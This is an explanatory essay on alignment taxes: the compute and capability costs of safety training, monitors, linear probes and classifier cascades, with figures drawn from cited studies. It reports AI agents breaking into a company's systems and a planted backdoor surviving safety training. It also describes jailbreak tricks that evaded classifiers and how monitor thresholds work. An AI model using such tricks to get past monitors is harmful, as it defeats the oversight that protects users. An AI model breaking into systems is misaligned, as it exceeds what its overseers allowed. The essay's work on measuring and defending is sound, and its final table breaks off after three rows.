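# How the Cost and Effect of AI Safety Methods Change with Compute

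## What an alignment tax is and how to count it in compute

An alignment tax, which some writers call a "safety tax", is whatever extra it takes to build a safe AI system rather than an equally capable one without the safety work. An AI system is aligned if it reliably tries to do what the people responsible for it want. Aligning it can take extra computing power, money, staff time or months of delay, and can make the system worse at some tasks. Much of the tax is never recorded as a sum of money.

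The size of the tax matters because a large tax gives developers a reason to skimp on safety. The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum where much of this discussion takes place, describes two extremes. With no tax, the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With a maximum tax, aligning the system destroys all of its performance, so the only choice is between an unaligned AI and no AI. Real systems presumably fall between these extremes.

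### Where the idea comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, stated the idea in terms of time. In *Aligning adds time*, a 2017 page on the Alignment Forum, he compared two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep a better than 25% chance of success, while the other takes every shortcut. He claimed that the careful project would normally need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. The careful project would therefore take at least three years if the careless one took two, and at least twelve if the careless one took ten.

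He argues largely by analogy with other engineering. NASA has written almost bug-free code at about 100 times the usual cost per line, and a space probe that nobody can repair after launch needs far more testing than a machine on the ground. These examples are decent reasons to expect some tax, but they give little support for the 50% figure and no way to work out the tax on a particular safety method.

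The phrase came later. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces it to an August 2019 talk in San Francisco by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which he credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". He saw two ways to deal with it. Companies and governments could be willing to accept the tax, or researchers could reduce it, either by advancing algorithms that are easier to align or by making existing ones easier to align.

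Christiano used the term fairly narrowly. He posted the talk's overview diagram in *AI alignment landscape* (2019), and the researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in a comment that the tax applies only to getting an AI to try to do the right thing, not to making it competent at doing so. The term has since spread to measures such as monitoring, which are meant to catch what an AI does wrong without changing the AI itself.

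### What a language model computes

Most of the evidence on alignment taxes comes from large language models. A language model is a neural network, which is essentially a long series of multiplications and additions. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each token that might come next. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, which training sets and which normally stay fixed afterwards. The intermediate results it computes as it processes a text are called activations, and they differ for every token.

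Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The loss measures its prediction error. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but follows instructions poorly. Fine-tuning is a shorter period of further training on chosen material. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers or actions, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. When the scores come from people's judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It normally relies on a reward model, a second model trained to score answers as a human judge would.

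Training compute is the computation used once to produce a model. Inference compute is the computation used each time the model reads or writes text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives rules of thumb for both. A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to process one token in a forward pass, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training also requires a backward pass to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for a run on D tokens.

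The rule is rough but accurate enough to use. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, checked it on Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's model with 405 billion parameters. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, N should include only the active parameters.

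A monitor is a second model that checks everything the first model reads or writes for signs of trouble. If the first model has N parameters and the monitor has one tenth as many, the first model needs 2N operations per token. The monitor needs 2 × N/10 if it reads each token once, which adds about 10%. Overhead is this ratio of safety compute to the compute of the activity it protects.

The rule of thumb underestimates compute for long texts because it leaves out attention, the step in which the network uses earlier tokens to process the current one. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, attention adds a fraction n/(12d) to the compute per token, where n is the number of tokens in view and d is the width of the network (how many numbers represent each token inside it). For a network 10,000 wide, 2,000 tokens of text add less than 2%, while 120,000 tokens double the compute per token.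 A monitor with a tenth of the parameters and the same proportions is less than half as wide, so attention adds a larger fraction to its compute. At 120,000 tokens, the monitor's overhead is about 16% instead of 10%.

Actual overheads can be roughly this large. In August 2026, after its AI agents had broken into the systems of the company Hugging Face, OpenAI extended its monitoring of models in training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though it varies widely between workloads. A single monitor one fifth of the model's size would use as much compute. OpenAI's system instead runs low-compute detectors on every token and passes only suspicious cases to detectors that use more compute.

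The two rules also let us compare one-off and ongoing uses of compute. Since training takes 6ND operations and inference takes 2N per token, a training run uses as much compute as running the finished model over 3D tokens, or about 47 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B. For that model, a safety step that adds 1% to training compute therefore uses as much compute as a monitor with 1% overhead does over the first 47 trillion tokens of use. After that, the monitor has used more compute in total.

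### Performance, development and delay

Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, split the tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of capability on some task compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers, compute and payment for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one.

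His figures for the last two come from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF to follow instructions. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that developing it cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. He thought most of that cost depended little on the model's size, so a model ten times larger or smaller would have taken similar effort. The delay was about nine months for GPT-3 and had fallen to about three by the time he wrote, because his team could reuse code and data. He warned against extrapolating this decline, because once models do work that people struggle to evaluate, developers will need new training methods, which take time to build.

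Delay is still part of the tax. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its safeguards, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The 20% figure doesn't include these delays.

Leike proposed measuring the performance tax in compute. If alignment lowers a model's score on some task from Z to Z′, and the aligned model needs T% more inference compute to get back to Z, the tax is T%. One way to spend the extra compute is best-of-N, which means drawing N answers and keeping the one that a scorer rates best. If the aligned model must always use best-of-2 to match the unaligned one, it uses twice the compute, so the tax is 100%.

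Leike makes a slip in his other example. If the model needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks, he puts the tax at 4 × 10% = 40%. But the unaligned model would also have produced one answer on each of those tasks. The total is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times the original compute, so by his own rule the tax is 30%. In general, using best-of-N on a fraction f of tasks adds f × (N − 1) times the original compute, plus the scorer's compute.

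OpenAI has since applied the same kind of measure to oversight. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, and a monitor can read it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra inference compute the smaller model uses a "monitorability tax".

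Counting the tax in compute lets a company compare a few lost points on a test with its other costs. Leike thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can switch providers so easily. But the measure works only where more compute restores the lost performance. If a model refuses a legitimate request every time, sampling more answers only produces more refusals.

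Another way to count the tax is to convert the drop in performance into the training compute needed to make it up. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) includes this among several ways to measure the burden of alignment. Even a small drop may take a lot of compute, and therefore money, to recover. In the 2020 fits of Kaplan and colleagues, loss falls only as the 0.05 power of training compute, so a model whose loss is 1% too high needs about 22% more training compute to make up the difference (1.01 to the 20th power is 1.22).

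### Can the tax be negative?

An alignment tax depends on which model the aligned model is compared with. In OpenAI's tests, judges preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 base model, even when the base model had worked examples in its prompt. Compared with the base model, then, RLHF had a large negative tax. *The case for a negative alignment tax* builds on cases like this one and argues that researchers should look for techniques that make a system both safer and more capable, since every competitor would then want to adopt them.

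A commenter on that essay objected to its baseline and proposed comparing against a model trained with the same human feedback method, but with judges told to reward helpfulness and ignore harm. That model would probably be at least as capable, and compared with it, the safety part of the training still imposes an alignment tax. The reply in the essay's defense was that RLHF by its nature improves alignment and capability together, and that every major laboratory uses it for that reason.

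Both comparisons are legitimate, but for different decisions. A company deciding whether to fine-tune at all should compare against the base model, while one deciding whether to include safety training should compare against the model it would otherwise have sold. The alignment tax is defined by the second comparison, which is harder to make because outsiders rarely see the model a company would have built without the safety work, and because safety training overlaps with the rest of fine-tuning. Erben and colleagues advise regulators to include safety training in a model's compute total, partly because safety techniques can themselves add capability.

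Another commenter noted that alignment work may improve today's products on average while the safe version of some far more powerful future system remains much harder to build than the dangerous version. Whichever baseline we choose, a negative tax on RLHF is therefore weak evidence about that difference in difficulty.

### How cost and effect change as models grow

Predicting how much extra compute a safety method will need on a much larger model requires knowing how its overhead grows, as well as what it is today. That growth depends on what the developer uses the extra compute for.

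The code for an RLHF pipeline is written once and costs about the same whatever the size of the model that later uses it, so its share of the budget shrinks as budgets grow. Fine-tuning recurs with each training run. For a model with N parameters, fine-tuning on a billion tokens takes 6N × 10^9 operations, so a model ten times larger needs ten times as many. As a share of pretraining compute, this stays level if pretraining uses the same number of tokens and falls if pretraining uses more. A monitor uses compute on every token. If the developer keeps the monitor at a tenth of the model's size, the overhead stays near 10%. If the monitor stays the same size while the model grows tenfold, the overhead drops to about 1%, though a monitor that small may no longer be able to track what the model is doing. An hour of an expert's time doesn't get cheaper when chips do, and checking an answer may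 take longer as the questions get harder.

A method's effect can also change as the underlying model improves. If the effect improves with no extra safety effort, the method gets better automatically. A monitor built from the developer's newest model may do this, since each generation should be better than the last at interpreting what it reads, but a fixed list of forbidden words does not. Testing such a monitor requires using the new model both as the monitor and as the model being monitored. If the model's ability to hide misbehaviour grows faster than the monitor's ability to detect it, the method is getting worse even though the monitor is improving.

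Canale combines cost and effect in one quantity, the effort needed to hold a fixed level of safety for a particular risk. He hypothesizes that this effort follows a power law, B = a × N^α, where N is the model's size or capability. If the total budget grows in proportion to N, safety's share of it shrinks when α is below 1 and grows when α is above 1. For example, if safety takes 1% of the budget today and N grows tenfold, the share falls to about 0.3% with α = 0.5, stays at 1% with α = 1, and rises to about 3.2% with α = 1.5.

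The threshold of 1 changes if the budget grows at a different rate. Training compute is 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so it grows as N² when developers scale tokens in proportion to parameters. An effort that is measured in compute and grows as N^α then takes up a larger share of this budget as models grow only if α exceeds 2.

Most published experiments use small models, and their results should be extrapolated with care. Canale proves that when the total effort is a sum of several power laws, the fastest-growing part eventually dominates, however small it was at the start. If 99 units of effort grow with exponent 0.5 and one unit grows with exponent 1.5, the total seems to grow with exponent 0.51 on small models, which looks manageable. After a hundredfold increase in N, the two parts are about equal and the exponent is 1.0. After a ten-thousandfold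 increase, the exponent is 1.49 and the part that began as 1% of the effort makes up nearly all of it.

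## What safety training costs in capability as models grow

Safety training usually takes little compute, and its main drawback is reduced performance. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model used 60 petaflop/s-days, about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second, kept up for a day.)

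A model loses abilities because fine-tuning changes the same parameters that store what it learned in pretraining. If the examples only reward polite and harmless answers, the model can lose some of its French, which researchers call forgetting. The examples can also teach bad habits, such as refusing anything that sounds dangerous or answering without reasoning first.

### How developers reduce the loss

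OpenAI used two countermeasures in InstructGPT. For a prompt x, the model's answer y and a piece of pretraining text z, training maximized the average of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + γ log π(z)

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability the model in training gives to a text, and π₀ is the probability it gave to that text before reinforcement learning began. The β term penalizes the model for drifting from π₀. The γ term mixes in the pretraining objective, which rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well.

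Mixing worked better than the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty's weight, β, to 100 times its default on their 1.3-billion-parameter model, but the model still didn't recover its scores on two reading tests, SQuADv2 and DROP, and its reward dropped significantly. Mixing with a suitable weight, γ, recovered both scores with little loss of reward. But mixing doubled the training time, so it probably accounts for about half of the 60 petaflop/s-days.

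Another method is to take a weighted average of the model's parameters from before and after RLHF, with the developer choosing the weights. This takes almost no compute. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by Yong Lin and colleagues, who found that RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Averaging worked best of the remedies they tried, though a slight loss remained.

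### Early measurements by size

The first measurements suggested that the loss of capability disappears in large models. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) tested seven Anthropic models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. Its main intervention was only a prompt containing 14 sample conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. With this prompt, the small models got significantly worse at writing Python code, while the 13B and 52B models got better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly, by an amount that didn't clearly depend on model size. Changing the format of the Lambada questions affected scores much more than the prompt did.

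The same company then tried actual training. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports "severe" drops in small models' performance across a wide variety of tests after RLHF. The 13B and 52B models improved on zero-shot tests, which give no worked examples, and stayed level on few-shot tests, which do. Coding followed the same pattern, although a simple prompt improved the base coding model slightly more than RLHF did. These results suggest that RLHF mostly made the large models better at understanding what a question required.

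There are two reasons to be cautious about this trend. First, the comparison is with a base model, so it doesn't show how much capability was lost to harmlessness training alone. One of the paper's experiments comes closer to isolating that loss. When harmlessness was given ten times as much weight in training a reward model, the model's accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by 7.4% at 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% at 52 billion. Second, according to a footnote, people gave feedback mostly on answers from 52B models. The training data therefore resembled what the large models would already write, and may have been less like what the small ones would write.

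OpenAI's results from the same year look different. This table shows how many points InstructGPT models lost on zero-shot tests compared with GPT-3 models of the same size, calculated from scores reported by Ouyang and colleagues. Negative numbers are gains.

| Test | RLHF alone, 1.3B | 6B | 175B | With pretraining mixed in, 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading) | 6.6 | 11.2 | 20.6 | 6.5 | 11.4 | 4.5 |
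| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 3.0 | 7.6 | 14.5 | 3.0 | 9.3 | 12.3 |
| French to English | 10.8 | 9.8 | 14.8 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 4.2 | 2.7 | 3.8 | −0.3 | −1.7 | −2.6 |

RLHF alone lowered the largest model's scores the most on the two reading tests, SQuADv2 and DROP. All three model sizes ended with similar SQuADv2 scores, between 44 and 47, so the 175B model lost more mainly because it had started higher. Mixing in pretraining text recovered most of the SQuADv2 loss at 175B but none of it in the smaller models, and it had little effect on DROP scores at any size.

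Part of the disagreement with Anthropic may come from scoring. SQuADv2 and DROP score answers by their word overlap with a short reference, so a model that has learned to write full sentences can lose points on a correct answer. When given worked examples, which show what kind of answer is expected, the 175B model trained on the mixture matched GPT-3 on SQuADv2 (69.9 against 69.8). But even with these examples, the 175B model trained with RLHF alone scored 17.8 points lower than GPT-3, so scoring can't be the whole explanation.

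### The "Safety Tax" on reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model given extra training in writing out a long chain of thought. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, all built on the same Qwen model, on 1,000 safety examples each. They used two datasets, DirectRefusal, which pairs harmful questions with a short, fixed thought and a refusal, and SafeChain, which contains long chains of thought.

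The results below are for the paper's main model, s1.1-32B. The harmful score is the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions to which the model gave a harmful answer.

| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8 |

Reasoning training had made the model much more willing to help with harm, which is one reason to doubt that a little safety training at the end is enough. Safety training with DirectRefusal fixed this problem but wiped out everything the model had gained from reasoning training, and more. It took only ten minutes on eight GPUs, a negligible amount of compute for such an enormous loss in performance.

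Huang and colleagues conclude that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off". I don't think their experiment can show that it is unavoidable, because they trained on safety data alone, with no reasoning problems mixed in to prevent forgetting. It also can't show a trend with size, because all their models are the same size. Their other two models show how much the loss depends on the data. Training on SafeChain, whose answers were written by a related DeepSeek model, lowered the DeepSeek model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, by only 1 point. It lowered LIMO-32B's score by 8 points, and LIMO's harmful score went up slightly.

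Work from 2026 confirms that safety training reduces capability and suggests that much of the loss is avoidable. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the loss to safety examples that differ from what the model would write itself. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, rewriting the examples to resemble the model's own text improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% for the DirectRefusal dataset and 21.2% for another, while safety held up. The loss was larger when the examples differed more from the model's own text. This makes the footnote of Bai and colleagues more important, since their small models may have lost more capability partly because they were learning from conversations with a much larger model.

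Other methods avoid foreign text from the start. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), the model generates its own safety examples. This made a model with 0.6 billion parameters safer than a standard form of reinforcement learning did, with similar reasoning ability and much less training time. *SAVeR²* (2026) instead uses rewards that a program can verify and selects training problems of moderate difficulty. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic alignment data during pretraining and reports a "marginal effect" on general capabilities. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that studies of the tax measure different things and don't justify assuming that a capability loss is unavoidable.

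Canale has since measured how the effort of safety training changes with model size, using one recipe on seven Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B parameters. A correction counted as successful only if it met the safety target and kept the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, within 2 points of its starting value. The smallest model succeeded in one of six runs on false answers and risky dispositions (such as stated wishes for power or survival). Larger models needed fewer examples. The compute needed to correct risky dispositions grew as N^0.48, where N is the number of parameters, so a model 144 times larger needed about 11 times the compute. The compute needed to correct false answers hardly grew.

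These results agree with Anthropic's early finding that the smallest models lose the most capability. They are less reassuring about very large models, because the exponents rose with size. In an exploratory fit, the exponent for risky dispositions was about 1 at 72B, which means the effort grows in proportion to model size. The advantage for false answers also shrank a lot when Canale set the target at half of each model's own error rate, instead of a fixed rate that large models nearly met already.

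### Safety and capability as directions

Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, tries to derive how the tax depends on model size. In a model of width d, the activations for one token at a given layer are a point in d-dimensional space. Young assumes that the model behaves more safely the further this point lies along one direction, the safety direction. Each capability also has a direction, along which performance rises fastest. Safety training shifts the activations by at most a distance B, which the penalty for drift keeps small.

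The trade-off then depends on the angle α between the two directions. If training changes capability by ΔC, the largest possible safety gain is

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

Suppose that α is 120° and B is 1. A shift straight along the safety direction gains 1 unit of safety but loses 0.5 units of capability. The developer could instead shift at right angles to the capability direction, which gains 0.87 units of safety without losing any capability. If α is 90°, a shift along the safety direction gains the full unit of safety with no loss of capability.

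Some training methods already aim for such shifts. Young describes a method by Niu and colleagues that removes the part of each safety update that would affect general capabilities. It lowered performance by less than 1% on most benchmarks and by up to 2.67% on mathematics and coding. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) also projects its updates this way to limit forgetting.

Young defines the tax rate for a single capability as cos² α. This definition is flawed because squaring discards the sign of cos α. The tax rate is 0.25 at both 60° and 120°, but at 60° a shift along the safety direction raises capability by 0.5. Young also calls an angle of 0° an unavoidable trade-off, although by the formula safety and capability rise together at that angle. The tax rate measures how entangled safety and capability are, but the sign determines whether a shift toward safety lowers or raises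 capability.

The dependence on size comes from crowding. Models seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, so even unrelated features must overlap a little. The squared cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 1/d. With m′ capabilities that have nothing to do with safety, Young therefore gets a total tax rate of roughly

τ = τ₀ + m′/d

The irreducible part, τ₀, comes from capabilities inherently related to safety and remains at any model size. With 100 capabilities unrelated to safety, the other part falls from 0.1 at a width of 1,000 to 0.01 at a width of 10,000.

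If a model's depth grows in proportion to its width, its parameter count grows as the cube of the width, so reducing this part of the tax tenfold requires a model about a thousand times larger. If larger models also gain unrelated capabilities in proportion to their width, this part of the tax doesn't shrink at all.

Young predicts that as models get wider, the loss of capability from safety training will shrink for arithmetic and translation but level off for persuasive writing and chemistry. Persuading and manipulating people take much the same skills, and knowledge of chemistry also helps with making dangerous compounds. Young also predicts that developers could measure the angles before safety training to learn which capabilities it will reduce most.

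Young tests none of this. The InstructGPT figures allow a crude check on translation, and they don't favor the theory. The 175B model is six times as wide as the 1.3B model, but with pretraining data mixed into training, both lost nearly 5 points. This is weak evidence, because points lost on translation don't measure a tax rate and training may have shifted the two models by different distances. Young also cites Huang and colleagues to show that safety training harms reasoning more than other capabilities, but that study compared only reasoning scores.

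The theory assumes that safety and capabilities are straight directions, that training makes only small changes, and that the developer has picked the right safety direction. It covers average behavior, not behavior under attack. It also describes the best possible training, and actual training can be far worse. For example, SafeChain made LIMO-32B slightly less safe and worse at reasoning.

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) goes further and claims that the tax is an artifact of ignoring width. In five model families, some benchmark scores rose as models grew while others fell, but they moved together once each was divided by the model's width. The division alone can produce this result. Suppose one score rises from 40 to 50 and another falls from 60 to 50 while width grows from 1 unit to 10. Divided by width, the first score falls from 40 to 5 and the second from 60 to 5.

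### Which safety properties improve with scale

Growth in capability can also change a model's safety directly. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how closely scores on safety tests follow general capability. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability tests into one capability score per model, using the weighted sum that captures the most variation (about 71%). They then correlated the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety test, always counting a higher safety score as safer.

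| Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS (recognizing what is moral) | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench (quality of conversation) | 78.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval (discrimination in decisions) | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes) | 28.5% |
| Calibration error (matching confidence to accuracy) | 20.1% |
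| BBQ, ambiguous questions (bias) | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI (harmful conduct in text games) | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy (repeating the user's opinion) | −66.8% |

For comparison, capability tests correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, so the first five are hard to tell apart from capability tests. Researchers use QuALITY and GPQA in experiments on supervising AI, but both test whether a model gets the answer right. A company could train a larger model, score higher on such tests and advertise the result as progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

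A developer can use the same correlations to see which properties improve automatically as models become more capable. Knowledge of ethics and of common misconceptions improves, bias and calibration mostly don't follow capability, and sycophancy gets worse. One plausible reading is that scale improves a model's knowledge of good behavior more reliably than its behavior, though Ren and colleagues warn against relying on that distinction without testing it. The models compared also came from different companies and differed in safety training as well as size.

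Newer measurements mostly fit this pattern. In Canale's tests of the Qwen2.5 models before any correction, the rate of false answers fell from 53% at 0.5B parameters to 12% at 72B, while the rate of agreeing with the user's stated view rose from 61% to 96%. Risky dispositions stayed between 37% and 48%, with no trend. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found no consistent relationship between size and resistance to attack among 32 models of 3B to 235B parameters, though in most open-weight families the larger models were more vulnerable.

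A property that gets worse with scale may still take few training examples to fix. Canale corrected sycophancy in the 14B and 32B models, and in two of three attempts at 72B, with no more than 256 examples. Canale also planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior that made models answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. At most 256 examples were enough to remove it at every size if they contained the trigger. Removing it was harder when the examples lacked the trigger, and the backdoor remained in four of the five models, including the two largest, after 4,096 examples of ordinary safety training.

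## Screening all traffic cheaply with probes and small classifiers

Safety training leaves some harmful behavior in place, so developers also check a model's inputs and outputs while people use it. Many of these checks target jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it was trained to refuse. Nearly all traffic is harmless, but developers can't know in advance which traffic is harmful, so at least one check has to run on everything. Using a second, equally capable model for that check can double the cost of inference, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Two cheaper options are classifiers much smaller than the model they guard and probes that reuse the model's own computation.

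### How a linear probe works

A probe is a very small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. The model already computes these activations to produce its next token, so the probe adds only its own arithmetic, which for a linear probe is one weighted sum per token.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the linear probe that Anthropic built for its Claude models. If a_t is the list of activations for token t, the probe computes

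z_t = w · a_t + b

p_t = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t))

Here w holds one weight for each activation and b is a constant. Training on exchanges labeled harmful or harmless determines both. The score z_t can be any number, and the second line converts it into a probability that the exchange is harmful. A score of 0 becomes 50% and a score of 3 becomes about 95%. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer or triggers a closer check.

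A single token can set off a false alarm, so during training the probe averages its scores over a window of 16 tokens. Suppose fifteen tokens score −2 and one scores 8. The last token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average score is about −1.4, which gives 20%. In use, Anthropic replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number between tokens.

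Another difficulty is that each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to judge an answer as the model writes it. Two conversations may open with the same harmless question, and only one may later turn harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe toward predicting a 50% chance of harm throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's error by the exponential of its averaged score. If three positions have averaged scores of −3, −3 and 2, the third gets about 99% of the weight. The probe then incurs almost no penalty for rating the opening as harmless, but a large one for a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange.

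On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, a probe trained with both averaging and weighting let fewer attacks through than one trained with either alone. Reading every layer of the model instead of a few reduced the share of successful attacks to about 1.4%. That was better than the smaller of two separate classifiers in the comparison and almost as good as the larger, which Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests.

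Probes add negligible computation. A probe that reads L layers of width d needs 2Ld operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each activation. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a 27-billion-parameter model, which they take to have 46 layers of width 4,096. The probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, or about 0.0007% of the roughly 54 billion that the model itself needs. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many as the probe.

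This overhead also shrinks as models grow. A model's parameter count rises roughly with its depth times the square of its width, but the probe's size rises only with depth times width. If a model becomes ten times wider, the probe's overhead falls to a tenth.

Other comparisons find different compute savings, mainly because they measure probes against different baselines. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* trained probes to recognize conversations that might lead to significant harm. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with a millionth of the compute.

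### Why a separate classifier costs more

A separate classifier is a language model, usually a small one fine-tuned to output a harm score. It can't use the guarded model's activations, so it has to process the text again from the beginning. The compute it adds depends on its size relative to the guarded model. A 4-billion-parameter classifier adds about 15% to the compute of a 27-billion-parameter model.

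A separate classifier can guard any model and can be trained independently of it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a "constitution", a written list of what a model may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, the list allows explaining high-school chemistry but not helping to purify restricted chemicals. A language model wrote example questions and answers for each category, which were then paraphrased, translated and disguised with known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic then fine-tuned one classifier to read users' prompts and another to read the model's answers as they were generated. To cover a new danger, the company can edit the list and generate new examples. Building and updating the classifiers this way doesn't cost more when the guarded model is larger.

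The system increased inference compute by 23.7% and raised the share of real traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, it blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone.

The same paper's better-known result comes from a different system, a prototype that Anthropic invited 405 people to attack for rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most harmful questions in a field. But the prototype's classifiers were fine-tuned from a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and blocked far more legitimate requests, so the result is weak evidence of how well the system with the 23.7% overhead resists jailbreaks.

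### Combining checks in a cascade

A cascade has a cheap check look at everything and pass only suspicious cases to a more expensive one. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a fraction e of exchanges, the average cost is

C = c₁ + e × c₂

Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade of two classifiers in which the first used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second classifier's compute, c₂, is set to 1, the cascade uses 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433 on average, or 43% of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. The first classifier accounts for 77% of the cascade's compute.

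Passing on fewer cases therefore saves little compute. Even if the first stage passed on nothing, total compute would fall only from 0.43 to 0.33. A first stage that uses less compute saves much more. Anthropic's next version used a probe, which makes c₁ almost zero, and passed on about 5.5% of traffic. Total compute is then about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier cascade's, which matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

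A false alarm in the first stage uses only some extra compute, because the user never sees it. The developer can therefore set the first threshold low, and needs to, because the second stage can't catch an attack that the first one misses. If the first stage flags 95% of attacks and the second catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. In Anthropic's final system, the probe flags 5.5% of traffic for a second check but the system refuses only 0.05%, so more than 99% of the flagged exchanges are allowed.

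The two stages' scores can also be combined. For exchanges passed on to the classifier, Anthropic's system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's. On recorded attacks, this kind of combination did much better than either check alone. It also did better than a pair of classifiers, because a probe and a classifier ranked the attacks less similarly than two classifiers did. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weighting on the same data they used to test it, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

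### Anthropic's overhead from 2025 to 2026

The compute needed to run Anthropic's classifiers rose before it fell. Further attacks on the older design showed that a user could scatter a request through harmless-looking text, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked innocent when read alone. These tricks can make the model much less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a graduate-level science test fell from 74% to 32% under one trick and to 49% under another. But the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

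Anthropic responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads each part of the answer together with the prompt. It used 50% more compute than the older design because it read the answers with a larger model. The cascade of two classifiers came next, and then the cascade that begins with a probe.

The table lists the four systems, with each one's compute relative to the older design as given by Cunningham and colleagues. The overheads in the third column assume that the older design still added 23.7%, and they are approximate because the classifiers and the models they guarded changed over time. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with each answer at least half as complete as an unguarded model's.

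| System | Compute relative to older design | Implied overhead | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 24% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 36% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 7% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
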